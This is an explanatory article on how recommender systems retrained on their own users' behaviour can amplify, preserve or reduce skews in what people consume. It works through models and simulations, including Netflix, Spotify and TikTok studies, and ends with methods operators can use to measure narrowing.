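As a recommender retrains on its users' responses, a skew in what they discovered can fade, persist or grow. The outcome depends largely on how the recommender turns its records into suggestions and on how much users find without it.

### How each method passes a skew on

Suppose five editors have worked on Wikipedia's article on the cello. Four of them read the same magazine feature about Pablo Casals and then edited his biography. The fifth saw a documentary about Jacqueline du Pré and edited hers. A sixth editor, who saw neither the feature nor the documentary, edits the cello article and asks for a suggestion.

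Collaborative filtering finds five overlapping histories, four with Casals and one with du Pré, so it suggests Casals. The magazine has now influenced someone who never read it. If the sixth and seventh editors both accept, the seventh's suggestion is based on a count of five to one and the eighth's on six to one. Casals's share of these edits rises from 80% to 83% and then 86%. If the software instead picked at random in proportion to the counts, it would suggest du Pré to one editor in five, and Casals's share would on average stay at 80%. Both rules spread one group's discoveries to other people, but only the rule that always suggests the most common choice enlarges the skew.

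Comparing text would avoid this problem, because both biographies are about famous cellists, regardless of how many people edited each. But this method mostly recommends topics already in the editor's history. If someone has edited only articles about music, their interest vector will be far from any article on chemistry, even one they might enjoy working on. The method can find obscure articles on familiar subjects, but it rarely finds articles on unfamiliar ones.

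A recommender that finds candidates by following links passes on a skew that other people created. An editor with a balanced history would still get mostly men as candidates if the articles in that history link mostly to men. The same applies to places, given the self-focus ratios of most language editions. Retraining doesn't change the links, so this skew grows only if editors keep adding links in the same pattern.

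### The loop as an equation

A simple model shows when the loop enlarges a skew. Let s be men's share of the biographies in an editor's latest log, and d their share of the biographies that the editor finds without the recommender. The adoption rate, η, is the share of the editor's choices that come from recommendations. It differs from uptake, because someone can ignore 49 suggestions out of 50 and still have a high adoption rate if they edit little else. The function f(s) gives men's share of the recommendations when men's share of the log is s. If the editor is equally willing to edit either kind of biography:

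next s = (1 − η)d + η·f(s)

Suppose d is 0.7 and the recommendations copy the log, so that f(s) = s. With an adoption rate of 0.5, the next share is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.7. The share stays at 0.7 in every later round, whatever the adoption rate, so the recommender inherits the bias without enlarging it.

Copying also lets temporary skews fade. If an evening of World Cup editing pushes the share up to 0.9, it falls to 0.8, 0.75 and 0.725 over the next three rounds. With an adoption rate of 0.8, it falls more slowly, to 0.86 and then 0.83.

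Most recommenders show the items with the highest scores, which tends to favour whatever is already ahead. One way to represent this is:

f(s) = s² / (s² + (1 − s)²)

When men make up 0.7 of the log, they make up 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.84 of the recommendations. The share then grows over several rounds:

| Round | Copying the log | Favouring the leader, η = 0.5 | Favouring the leader, η = 0.8 |
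|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Eventually | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.94 |

Men's share stops growing because the editor still finds some articles independently, and 30% of the biographies found this way are of women. With an adoption rate of 0.5, these make up 0.5 × 0.3 = 15% of all the editor's biographies, so men's share could not pass 85% even if the recommender suggested only men. With a rate of 0.8, the limit is 94%. If the editor relied entirely on recommendations, this limit would disappear and men's share would approach 100%.

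Real adoption rates vary widely. The average editor in the SuggestBot experiment took up about two suggestions in four months. If that editor worked on 50 articles in that time, the adoption rate would be 0.04, and even the leader-favouring rule would move the share only from 0.70 to 0.71. Recommendations accounted for nearly half of all listens on Yandex's music service, so the middle column of results fits that service better.

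The loop can also create a skew where users' own discoveries have none. Suppose d is 0.5, but by chance men make up 0.55 of the first log. Near an even split, the leader-favouring rule roughly doubles any lead, so the lead grows if more than half of the choices come from recommendations. At an adoption rate of 0.8, men's share rises to 0.58, then 0.62, and eventually settles at about 0.89. At an adoption rate of 0.4, their share falls back towards 0.5. An auditor who finds a heavily skewed log therefore can't assume that users' own discoveries were equally skewed.

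Training on the whole history instead of the latest log slows these changes but leads to the same end result. The equation leaves out changes in what people like and in who uses the system.

### Copying proportions and picking the leader

In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) study the same distinction in models retrained on data that includes their own output. They imagine photographs of female healthcare workers, two-thirds of them nurses and one-third doctors, with nothing in the pictures to tell them apart. A model that aims for the most correct labels will label every one a nurse. If people post those labels online and the next model learns from them, doctors become rarer in the data. A model that instead labels a random two-thirds as nurses keeps the original proportions, although it gets more labels wrong.

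They also proved a limit on the damage. Suppose that each round adds m labels from people and k from the model, and that training never shifts the bias by more than δ from that of its data. The model's bias then differs from the original human bias by at most:

(m + k) / m × δ

The fraction k / (m + k) corresponds to the adoption rate η, so the limit is δ / (1 − η). If training adds at most two percentage points, the model will end up off by at most four points at an adoption rate of 0.5, and by at most ten at 0.8. The proof assumes that people's own labels keep following the original proportions, which in a recommender would mean that what users discover independently never changes.

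Fleder and Hosanagar (2009) had described a version of the loop well before this, in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*. They modelled a shop with two products and a recommender that always suggests whichever has sold more to similar customers. A customer accepts the recommendation with probability r, and otherwise buys the first product with probability p. The chance of buying the first product is therefore p(1 − r), plus r if that product is recommended.

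Early luck matters in this model. Suppose p is 0.7 and r is 0.5. If the first product gets ahead, each customer buys it with probability 0.85. If the second gets ahead, the probability of buying the first falls to 0.35, so the second tends to stay ahead even though 70% of customers would have chosen the first without help. The record would then show the opposite of customers' original preference.

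### Simulations in which tastes stay fixed

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt later simulated larger catalogues in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2018). They created communities of 100 users with fixed tastes and added ten new items each round. Each user chose one item per round, never the same one twice. Users knew almost exactly how much they would like each item, but they gave less weight to items lower in the list. The tenth item got about 16% of the first item's weight, so a user would choose a first item worth 0.2 over a tenth item worth 1.

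The researchers mixed the newest items into every list to stand in for discovery outside the recommender. They compared two training schedules. In one, the system trained once after 50 rounds and ran for another 50. In the other, it trained after ten rounds and retrained in each of the remaining 90.

To measure how alike users became, Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the one the system considered most similar. They divided the number of items both had chosen by the number either had chosen, and compared the result with that of an ideal recommender that knew everyone's tastes. After a single training, users became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender, but the difference soon faded. With repeated training, every method except random recommendation made users more alike than the ideal recommender did, and the difference kept growing without the items suiting them correspondingly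 better. The users whom the system served worst generally became most like the users they were paired with.

The methods differed roughly as the cello example would suggest. When the researchers paired users at random, recommending the most popular items made them most alike. A method based on users' social contacts came next, along with matrix factorisation, a form of collaborative filtering that summarises each user and item as a short list of numbers. Matching items by their attributes had the smallest effect of the non-random methods. Averages over ten simulated worlds support these comparisons, but the communities were small and the researchers chose how strongly an item's place in the list affected users.

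In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020), Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues started instead from real records, using MovieLens 1M, which holds about a million ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 people. Men gave 75% of the ratings. The researchers ran 20 rounds with each of three recommenders. The first suggested the most popular films a user had not rated, and the second drew on users with similar ratings. The third was Bayesian personalised ranking (BPR), which learns to rank the films a user has rated above the rest.

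The average popularity of the recommended films rose under all three algorithms, most steeply under BPR, and the algorithms recommended fewer different films overall. Men's and women's recorded genre preferences also became more alike. The women's moved towards the original average for all users, which the men dominated, while the men's moved slightly away from it. The women's profiles also changed significantly more from their own starting points than the men's did. Mansoury and colleagues attribute this to men having given more ratings, which made films that men had rated more likely to appear in everyone's recommendations.

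These changes are in the system's picture of the users, not in what the users like. Every film added to a profile came from a recommendation, so the simulation had no outside discovery. This corresponds to an adoption rate of 1 for new data in the loop equation, and only the million original ratings slowed the drift. The simulated users also accepted films according to their position in the list, whatever their own tastes. A real woman could skip recommended films she disliked, which would reduce the effect. The result is best read as what would happen to a minority group that followed the recommendations closely.

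Mansoury and colleagues give a formula for the rise in a log's average popularity. If the log holds D ratings and users add K ratings of recommended items whose average popularity is θ higher than the log's, the log's average rises by Kθ / (D + K). With 9,000 old ratings, 1,000 new ones and a θ of 50, the rise is 5. The formula guarantees growth only if θ stays positive in every round, which an operator can check.

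Khenissi, Boujelbene and Nasraoui (2020), in *Theoretical Modeling of the Iterative Properties of User Discovery*, proved a more extreme result for whole groups of items, such as film genres. They assumed that users see only what the system recommends, and that the system always ranks familiar groups above unfamiliar ones. Once a user has seen more groups than fit in one list, no new group can reach the list, and relevant groups the user has not seen become a permanent "blind spot".

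The second assumption is very strong. To support it, Khenissi and colleagues trained a recommender on MovieLens and found that its predicted ratings averaged 3.13 for films in genres a user had seen and 3.00 for films in genres the user had not. With averages this close, many films from unfamiliar genres could still rank above films from familiar ones. The blind spot shrank when the researchers filled part of each list at random. They also report that the average number of new genres discovered per round falls towards zero, but with only 18 genres this would happen even to someone who discovered them all.

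### When recommendations change what people like

In all these models, the loop distorts the record of users' tastes while the tastes stay the same. Growth without any limit requires a different assumption, that seeing an item changes how much a person wants it. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, worked out when this would drive a user's interest to an extreme. In their simplest version, interest in an item changes each time the system shows it:

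next interest = (1 + k) × interest + b

Whether repetition is dangerous depends on how people react to it. Suppose b is 0 and interest starts at 1. For a fan who becomes more enthusiastic with each showing, k might be 0.1. Ten showings then raise interest to 2.6, and it keeps growing as long as the showings continue. For someone who gradually tires of the item, k might be −0.1. Ten showings then reduce interest to 0.35, and further showings bring it towards 0.

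A more general version allows for chance. A user's interest in an item grows or falls without limit, and stays extreme, if each showing changes it by a limited amount and if strong interest tends to strengthen, and strong dislike to deepen, by at least some fixed amount. Even random recommendations would eventually have this effect if the system kept showing the same items forever.

Jiang and colleagues simulated one user choosing from 100 items, shown five at a time, for 5,000 steps. Clicking an item changed the user's interest in it by a small fixed amount, and passing it over changed that interest equally in the opposite direction. For about half of the items, a click lowered interest, which pulls it back towards neutral, so runaway growth came from the other half. Two standard algorithms that sometimes try uncertain items to learn about them (exploration) quickly narrowed to the five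 items whose appeal grew fastest with clicks. A recommender given the list of these items in advance drove interest to extremes fastest, and one that chose at random did so slowest.

When the catalogue grew at a steady rate, both exploring algorithms stopped driving interest to extremes because they kept trying the new items. Recommenders with perfect knowledge of the user still drove interest to extremes, so greater accuracy does not prevent this if exposure changes users' tastes. Jiang and colleagues also tested their theory on MovieLens data, but the result depended on how they estimated users' interest.

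In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021) objected that this model treats items as unrelated, whereas collaborative filtering works because a user's reaction to one item helps predict their reactions to others. They modelled a matrix factorisation system that scores each item by combining its features with an estimate of what the user likes, then converts the score into a predicted chance that the user will like the item. Their main assumption is that users are slightly more likely to like positively scored items than the system predicts, and slightly less likely to like negatively scored ones.

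A fairly impressionable user might have a sensitivity of 0.5 on the paper's scale from 0 to 1. For an item with a score of 0.5, the system predicts a 62% chance of a positive reaction, but the true chance is 79%. The system learns from this and raises the score. At a score of 1 it predicts 73%, but the true chance is now 85%, so it raises the score again. Kalimeris and colleagues proved that, as long as the items vary enough in their features, the scores balance only when all of them are zero, and any departure from that point grows. This follows closely from the assumption, because the user's reaction is always stronger than the system predicts.

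In simulations with up to 100,000 items, the predicted chance of liking each item moved towards either 0 or 1. The recommendations concentrated fastest when the system strongly favoured the highest-scoring items, which is also the condition that enlarges a skew in the loop equation. Even when only 0.1% of the catalogue was of a problematic kind that appealed to the user, the system recommended it more and more.

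Kalimeris and colleagues also ran a three-week experiment on Facebook's video recommender. They selected people for whom videos likely to contain borderline nudity made up more than a quarter of what they saw in a week. They cut the ranking scores of such videos to a tenth for one group of 37,000 and left the scores unchanged for a control group of the same size. The first group saw progressively fewer of these videos, and its likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. The system had evidently been showing these people more of the videos than was good for engagement. But the experiment did not measure whether earlier recommendations had strengthened their taste for them, so it doesn't confirm the theory of drifting preferences.

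### When poorly served users leave

A recommender can lose evidence of a taste even if nobody's taste changes, because people who get poor recommendations may stop using it. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) gives an example with 1,000 users, 495 in one group and 505 in another. In each round, the platform finds something to recommend to 40% of the first group and 50% of the second. Everyone else leaves, and newcomers replace them in the proportions the two groups had at the start of the round. After one round, the first group has about 470 members on average. At these rates, it would make up less than 5% of users after 30 rounds.

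*Stay or Stray* (Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues, August 2026) analyses a system of this kind in which the recommender also learns. It divides users into a majority who want popular items and a minority who want niche ones. When someone arrives, the recommender guesses the person's group from a set of features. If the guess is right, members of that group become more likely to come back, and if it is wrong, they become less likely to. The recommender retrains on whoever arrives, and it learns much faster than users change their habits.

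The paper's condition for bias to emerge can be written as an inequality. Niche users start to drift away when:

p × a × C > (1 − p) × b × N

Here p is the majority's share of the user base, and a and b are the rates at which majority and niche users arrive. N measures how strongly niche users' typical features stand out. C measures how far the typical features of the two groups point in the same direction. Both adjust for how much individuals vary.

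If C is negative, the groups look clearly different, so the inequality can never hold and the system keeps both groups however small the minority is. If C is positive, the majority's data pull the recommender towards treating niche users as majority users, and the outcome depends on C, N, and the groups' sizes and arrival rates. If C and N are equal and both groups arrive at the same rate, niche users drift away once the majority exceeds half of the user base. If majority users come to arrive twice as often, and C and N stay the same, that threshold falls to a third. Each departure can make the next more likely, but the niche group disappears entirely only if the threshold does not rise as its members leave.

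Shashidhar and colleagues also proved that the system can't lose both groups, because a recommender fitted to the people who arrive will do at least as well as guessing for at least one of them. Even when C is positive, some balances between the groups allow both to stay.

Early trends can mislead an operator who checks only the first few rounds into concluding that the system is serving everyone. In one simulation, the two groups each had a share of 0.5, and the threshold for the majority's share began at 0.532. Both groups' arrival rates rose at first. As majority users began to arrive more often than niche users, the threshold fell to 0.49, just below the majority's actual share, and the niche group then declined until it disappeared.

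The researchers compared the theory with about 410 million interactions from a commercial music service. They called users niche-heavy or popular-heavy if at least 70% of their interactions were with that kind of item, and counted them as having left after 30 days without activity. Nearly half of the niche-heavy users left, compared with a quarter of the popular-heavy ones. When the researchers fitted their model to these data, it met the condition for bias, and in a simulation from that starting point, the niche group disappeared.

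The difference in departures is large, but the comparison is observational. Niche-heavy users may have left because the catalogue lacked what they wanted, or because they used the service less to begin with. Someone with only three plays is also more likely than a heavy user to have a very high or very low share of niche plays. The simulation shows that the theory is compatible with the service's data, but it doesn't show that poor recommendations caused the departures.

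### What to check in a real system

An operator can start by estimating the adoption rate, since a low rate limits how far the recommender can change users' records. One way is to log how users reached each item they acted on, then count how many actions in the training data came through recommendations. This count will usually be too high, because users would have taken some of those actions anyway. Sharma and colleagues estimated that this was true of at least three-quarters of clicks on one kind of Amazon recommendation. If half of the logged actions came through recommendations and the same proportion applied, the effective adoption rate would be about 0.13. An operator can estimate the rate directly by withholding a random sample of recommendations, as Spotify does.

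The operator also needs to know whether the recommender reproduces the skew in its data or exaggerates it. To find out, the operator can group users by their histories and compare each group's histories with its recommendations. Suppose men make up 60% of the biographies in one group's histories and 66% in its recommendations, while in another group the figures are 70% and 82%. The second group's share is 10 points higher in the histories and 16 points higher in the recommendations, a ratio of 1.6. A small disturbance fades if this ratio multiplied by the adoption rate is below 1, and grows if the product is above 1, at least until users' own discoveries stop it.

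Some recommenders reduce the skew. In the one that Park audited, the largest news category had a much smaller share of recommendations than of clicks, although the recommender could still have favoured the leading articles within each category.

A platform can learn what users discover without help by withholding personalised recommendations from a random group for several months. What this group finds through searches and links gives an estimate of d. The platform can then take the same measure among users who still get recommendations. If their results gradually move away from the first group's, the recommender is probably changing people's tastes or habits, and models in which tastes are fixed will understate the risk. If the two stay close, there is less reason to fear the runaway growth that Jiang and Kalimeris describe.

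The operator should count departures separately for each group of users, because the overall average can look good even as a minority leaves. At every retraining, the operator should also check each group's share of both the training data and registered accounts. Chaney and colleagues also advise recording which recommender was running at the time of each action. Without this record, nobody can later tell whether a change in the data came from the users or from a new version of the system.

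## Measuring whether recommendations narrow over time

An operator who keeps these records can check whether people's consumption narrows as the recommender retrains. Published findings conflict, partly because researchers measure different things. A recommender can broaden what each person consumes while concentrating total consumption on fewer items, and the same person's viewing can look narrow over a day but broad over several months.

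### What "narrower" can mean

Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, give an example with four users and four items. At first each user consumes a different item, A, B, C or D. A recommender then leads all four to consume both A and B. Each user now consumes two items instead of one, so individual diversity has risen. But nobody consumes C or D any more, so collective diversity has fallen.

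The four users also now consume the same items. User overlap, the measure Chaney and colleagues used, is the number of items both people in a pair have consumed divided by the number that at least one of them has consumed. Here it rises from 0 to 1 for every pair.

Many studies measure diversity with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It is 0 when every item has the same count and approaches 1 when a single item out of many has nearly everything. One way to write it is:

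Gini = (sum of the gaps between every pair of counts) / (number of items × total count)

Suppose a listener plays one artist six times, another three times and a third once. The gaps between pairs of play counts are 3, 5 and 2, which total 10. Dividing by 3 artists × 10 plays gives a Gini coefficient of 10 / (3 × 10) = 0.33. The same formula gives the collective Gini for a whole catalogue. In the example with four users, the items' counts go from 1, 1, 1, 1 to 4, 4, 0, 0, and the collective Gini rises from 0 to 0.5.

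When researchers calculate the coefficient for an individual, they often include only the items that person has consumed, so it measures evenness rather than breadth. Someone who plays one song ten times scores 0, and so does someone who plays ten songs once each. All four users in the example score 0 before and after the recommender is introduced, although each has doubled their range.

The result also depends on the comparison. An auditor can compare what people consume now with what they consumed in the past, with what others who rely less on recommendations consume, or with what they would have consumed if the platform had shown everyone a list of bestsellers. A person's consumption may have narrowed since last year and still be broader than it would have been with the bestseller list. Both sides of any comparison need similar numbers of clicks or plays, which is why Park used count matching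 in the news audit.

### Two years of simulated shopping and listening

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, compared people who rely on recommendations to different degrees and followed each group over time. They started from the real purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 users of the music site Last.fm. The Amazon data covered 1,448 items, some as broad as "coffee", and the Last.fm data covered 9,254 artists.

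The researchers used six months of real data to train and test eight recommenders, then simulated the next two years day by day. The simulated people were active on the same days as the real ones and chose the same number of items. At the end of each month, the researchers retrained each recommender on the simulated people's choices.

The adoption rate was the probability that a person would pick from the recommender's list of 20 items, with higher-scored items more likely to be chosen. Otherwise, the person chose from a separate set made up of the most popular items overall (40%), the items that person had consumed most (40%) and randomly selected unfamiliar items (20%). The researchers ran the simulation with adoption rates of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.

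At the end of the two years, Last.fm listeners who relied more on recommendations had spread their plays more evenly over their artists, whichever recommender they used. The differences among Amazon customers were small. With some recommenders, each customer's purchases became steadily more even as the adoption rate rose, while with others they became slightly less even at moderate rates and then more even again at higher ones.

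Collective diversity depended much more on the recommender. On Amazon, the collective Gini under a method called SpectralCF was 0.71 when nobody used the recommendations and 0.95 when everybody always did. For example, among a few sample items under this method, coffee, the most popular, sold 36% more at an adoption rate of 0.8 than at 0.2, while all the others sold less, with electrical outlets down 86%. On Last.fm, collective concentration changed little under any recommender.

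Much of this variation was foreseeable from the first test, before the loop began. That test measured each recommender's coverage, the share of the catalogue that it recommended to at least one person. On Amazon, SpectralCF covered 1.7% of the catalogue, or about 25 items. DCN-V2 covered 4.1%, BPR covered 7.5%, and the other five covered between 39% and 71%. SpectralCF, DCN-V2 and BPR were also the three recommenders under which collective concentration rose most sharply and user overlap more than doubled.

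On Last.fm, by contrast, SpectralCF covered 57% of the artists. Even the narrowest recommender there covered about 7%, or about 670 artists for 366 listeners. The choice of algorithm alone therefore does not reliably predict the effect on a particular catalogue. Calculating coverage takes little computation, and an operator can check it before releasing a new version.

The researchers tracked the results for each adoption rate month by month and found that the average individual Gini rose throughout the two years on both datasets. They conclude that the loop gradually narrows what individuals consume, and that the apparent gain from relying more on recommendations is "illusory". Collective concentration also rose, but more and more slowly. User overlap grew markedly on Amazon and fell very slightly on Last.fm.

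### Whether the recommender caused the decline

Individual Gini rose at every adoption rate, apparently including zero. At zero, the recommender still retrains each month, but nobody chooses anything from its lists, so something else in the simulation must be making people's consumption less even.

One likely cause is the way the simulated people choose for themselves. Four-fifths of their candidates are items that are already popular or that they already consume often. Within this set, the appeal of an item to a person is roughly:

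appeal = (the person's Gini) × ln(1 + the item's total consumption) + random noise

The formula also gives rare items a small bonus. Apart from the noise, it has no term for how much a particular person likes a particular item. Suppose one item has been consumed 1,000 times and another ten times. At a neutral setting for randomness, and ignoring the noise and the bonus, someone with a Gini of 0.2 is about 2.5 times as likely to choose the popular item as the other, and someone with a Gini of 0.5 is about 9.5 times as likely. People whose consumption is uneven are therefore drawn more strongly to popular items, and buying those items repeatedly can make their consumption more uneven still, creating a feedback loop even without a recommender.

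The measure itself may be another cause. The paper defines it over a person's whole consumption history, and a longer history can have a higher Gini even if tastes never change. Someone who buys coffee 80% of the time and tea 20% of the time must have a Gini of 0 after two purchases, because they have bought either one item twice or two items once each. After ten purchases, they will typically have bought coffee eight times and tea twice, which gives a Gini of 0.3. The simulated histories start with six months of real data, so they are past the earliest stage of this effect, but they still grow about fivefold.

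Trying new things can also raise the Gini coefficient. A listener who has played two artists five times each has a coefficient of 0. If the listener then plays two new artists once each, the coefficient rises to 0.33, which counts as a loss of diversity.

Subtracting the change at an adoption rate of zero from the change at a higher rate isolates the recommender's effect. Suppose the average Gini rises from 0.30 to 0.50 without recommendations, and from 0.25 to 0.45 among people who rely on them heavily. Both groups become less even by 0.20, so the recommender has changed the level of the Gini but not its trend. Barlacchi and colleagues report a similar pattern on Amazon, where the curves for different adoption rates have similar shapes. The curves for Last.fm vary somewhat more.

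Calling the difference between adoption rates "illusory" is therefore too strong. If two groups decline in parallel, the one that started with more even consumption still has more even consumption at the end. A better reason to doubt the gain is that it may not involve new discoveries. On Last.fm, the most popular artists gained plays mainly from people who already listened to them. The researchers describe the more even listening under SpectralCF as a shift of attention among artists that people already played. Item-based collaborative filtering, which recommends items that tend to occur in the same histories, did bring new listeners to niche artists.

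A few months earlier, the same team had reached a more favourable conclusion about individuals in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025). They ran a similar two-year simulation with 2,191 Amazon customers and seven recommenders, and compared individual diversity only at the end. Moving from no reliance on recommendations to full reliance reduced the average individual Gini by 11% to 35%, which they described as broader individual purchasing. Collective concentration increased under most of the recommenders.

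The 11% figure comes from LightGCN, a method that uses the network of links between people and their purchases. At full adoption, LightGCN recommended only the 20 most popular items, and the average overlap between customers was 110% higher than without recommendations. A customer who spreads purchases evenly over the same 20 items as everyone else will have a low Gini, but few people would call that range of purchases broad. The researchers attribute most of the apparent gain in diversity to repeat purchases of items that were already popular.

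The 35% figure comes from NeuMF, a neural network that was also the most accurate of the seven. It reduced user overlap by 33%, and at full adoption it left collective concentration about the same as without recommendations. Retraining on behaviour therefore does not inevitably increase concentration. However, neither method made much difference to the tenth of customers who bought least, about whom a recommender also has the least evidence.

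Both simulations are more useful for comparing recommenders than for predicting whether real people's tastes will narrow. Each takes its baseline from its own choice model, and a baseline that relies so heavily on popular and familiar items can make a recommender look good for individuals at the end but bad as the months pass.

### Better algorithms at Netflix

Netflix periodically keeps an old version of its recommender running for a small group of subscribers, while everyone else receives each improvement as the company releases it. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) analyse one of these tests, which covered 8,559,252 subscribers over 60 days between February and April 2025. The improvements were routine, such as changes to the design of the models and to the weight they gave to plays and thumbs ratings. None was designed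 to promote less popular titles.

The researchers called the top 5% of titles by plays "superstars", the bottom half the "long tail", and everything between them the "middle tail". The newer algorithms moved recommendations away from the superstars, mostly to the middle tail, and viewing shifted the same way. The long tail's share hardly changed.

| Effect of the newer algorithms | Change |
|---|---|
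| Concentration of recommendations across titles | −5.7% |
| Concentration of plays across titles | −1.2% |
| Different titles played per user | +1.2% |
| Total plays per user | +0.62% |
| Hours viewed per user | +0.37% |

Concentration here is the index Park applied to news categories, calculated over titles instead. It fell about a fifth as much for plays as for recommendations. Viewers can still search for a hit or continue a series they have started, so what they watch changes less than what the platform recommends.

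Aridor and colleagues explain the shift with a simple model in which the recommender suggests a superstar whenever it can't tell what a viewer would like best. Suppose a superstar is the best choice for 60% of viewers, a middle-tail title for 30% and a long-tail title for 10%. If the system identifies half of the viewers who prefer the middle tail and a tenth of those who prefer the long tail, it recommends the superstar to 84% of viewers. If better algorithms raise those rates to 60% and 15%, the superstar's share of recommendations falls to 80.5%, and the middle tail's rises from 15% to 18%. The long tail gains only half a percentage point, because few viewers prefer it and the system has little data on its titles.

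In this model, part of a hit's lead comes from weak evidence about everything else. The experiment suggests that a better algorithm can remove some of that lead without any new kind of data. But the half of the catalogue with the fewest plays gained almost nothing, and that is where a recommender is most likely to treat undiscovered items as unappealing.

The number of titles that users watched for at least 30 minutes on the first day, or to the end if shorter, rose by 1.3%, so the extra titles were not just ones that people sampled and abandoned. The average title was of similar quality by the study's measures, although the share that received a thumbs-up fell slightly. The effects on engagement held steady or grew over the 60 days.

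Another Netflix study estimates what would happen if the company replaced its recommender. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, which first appeared in November 2025, fits a model of choice to 35 days of viewing by about two million American users. In the model, each title has some appeal to each user, and appearing on the home page adds to that appeal. The researchers then use the model to calculate what people would watch if they were shown other sets of recommendations. The study measures engagement as the probability that someone plays anything on a given day.

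| Replacement for the current recommender | Engagement | Concentration index | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% | −0.7% |
| The most popular titles | −12% | +42.5% | −0.1% |
| Matrix factorisation | −4% | +37.5% | +1.1% |

Matrix factorisation represents the kind of system Netflix used about ten years earlier, though the researchers used a basic, untuned version. By the concentration index, the current recommender spreads viewing far more widely than either matrix factorisation or a list of hits, and almost as widely as random recommendations. Simulations that rely on matrix factorisation, including several that found popularity bias growing over time, may therefore exaggerate the concentration that a mature commercial system would cause.

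Replacing the recommender with a list of hits, however, would barely change the Gini coefficient. The two measures can disagree because the concentration index responds mainly to the largest shares, whereas the Gini reflects differences throughout the catalogue. On a service with ten films, six might each get a sixth of the viewing while nobody watches the other four. Alternatively, one film might get half of the viewing while the other nine share the rest equally. The Gini is 0.4 in both cases, but the concentration index is 0.17 in the first and 0.28 in the second. If an auditor reports only one measure, the choice of measure partly determines the conclusion.

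The model predicted fairly well the results of a separate experiment in which Netflix randomly made some kinds of title more prominent, with a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual shifts in viewing. But the estimates describe an immediate switch to another recommender, when users would still have the knowledge and habits they formed under the current one and the new one would not have spent years training on its own results.

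Netflix employees wrote both studies, along with one co-author who was a paid contractor during the earlier one. The employees on that study also held a financial stake in the company. The results favour Netflix's recommender, and outsiders can't repeat the work without the company's data. The holdback experiment was large and randomised, so the direction of its effects is credible, but it compared one personalised system with a slightly older one. It therefore can't show the effect of personalisation compared with none, or whether any single version narrows people's viewing as it retrains.

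It also measured how viewing was spread across titles, not how varied each person's viewing was. If a viewer replaces one hit crime drama with two lesser-known ones, viewing becomes less concentrated and the viewer's count of titles rises, but their range of genres stays the same.

### Variety within one person

Spotify ran an experiment on this question in April and May 2019, when it was introducing podcasts to music listeners. Holtz and colleagues analysed data on 852,937 subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. Everyone saw a row of ten suggestions headed "Podcasts to Try". For one group, a neural network used each person's music history and demographic details to choose the podcasts. The other group saw the podcasts most popular among people of the same age group, gender and country.

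Personalisation increased the number of podcasts streamed per user by 28.9%. Among users who streamed any, the average variety of categories, measured by entropy, was 11.5% lower in the personalised group. Listeners in that group also differed more from one another, and a measure of how far each person's mix was from the group's average was 6% higher.

The 11.5% figure mixes the effect on individuals with a change in who listened. Some people given personalised recommendations would have played nothing if they had seen only the popular podcasts. Holtz and colleagues therefore also estimated the effect on people who would have listened in either group, and again found that variety fell, by 0.07 on the entropy scale. This estimate depends on statistical assumptions about who those people were.

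Such short histories also make differences in entropy hard to interpret. People who listened only because of the personalised suggestions streamed about 1.5 podcasts on average. The researchers divided each stream equally among the podcast's category tags, so one podcast gives an entropy of 0 if it has one tag and 0.69 if it has two. The average entropy in the comparison group was about 0.62. Part of the difference between the groups could therefore reflect how many tags the podcasts had rather than how many kinds of podcast people chose. Holtz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two.

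The experiment also lasted only two weeks, and Spotify did not update the suggestions during that time, so it shows the effect of a single set of recommendations without a feedback loop. Variety fell less, by 3.3%, among podcasts that people started from other parts of the app. The researchers take this as a sign that recommendations may change what people look for on their own. But people who found podcasts in the suggestions and later returned to them through their library could produce the same result.

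Other field evidence from that period conflicts. According to Holtz and colleagues, an experiment by Lee and Hosanagar found that a recommender left individual diversity unchanged or slightly higher but reduced collective diversity. Claussen and colleagues found in an experiment on a news site that personalisation reduced individual diversity, even in parts of the site that were not personalised. The studies used different comparisons and measures. Lee and Hosanagar studied how sales were spread over products, while Holtz and colleagues studied categories and compared personalised suggestions with popular ones.

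Short-video apps provide much longer histories. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (Masood, Kannan and colleagues, 2025) analysed up to 160 days of TikTok viewing records from each of 100 volunteers, nearly all under 35. An AI model sorted the videos into 100 clusters by content, such as street interviews or make-up tutorials. On a typical day, each person received videos from about 52 clusters but spent about half of their viewing time on five. Over the whole period, the top five clusters accounted for only 22% of viewing time, because people's favourites changed from day to day.

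An audit of a single day would therefore make TikTok users' viewing look much narrower than an audit of several months would. Choosing the top five clusters after each day ends also exaggerates the daily concentration, because a few long videos can put a cluster among them by chance. The long-run figure is still well above the 5% that perfectly even viewing would give. But it is little evidence of how much the recommender contributes, because the records have no comparison group and people would have favourite subjects on any service.

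The clearest sign of narrowing on a live platform comes from *PersonaAct* (2026), in which software agents with assigned personalities used new accounts to watch videos on Bilibili, a Chinese video site. As the agents watched more, each run of 50 recommended videos covered fewer categories. Every run was the same length, so the fall can't come from counting categories over a longer history.

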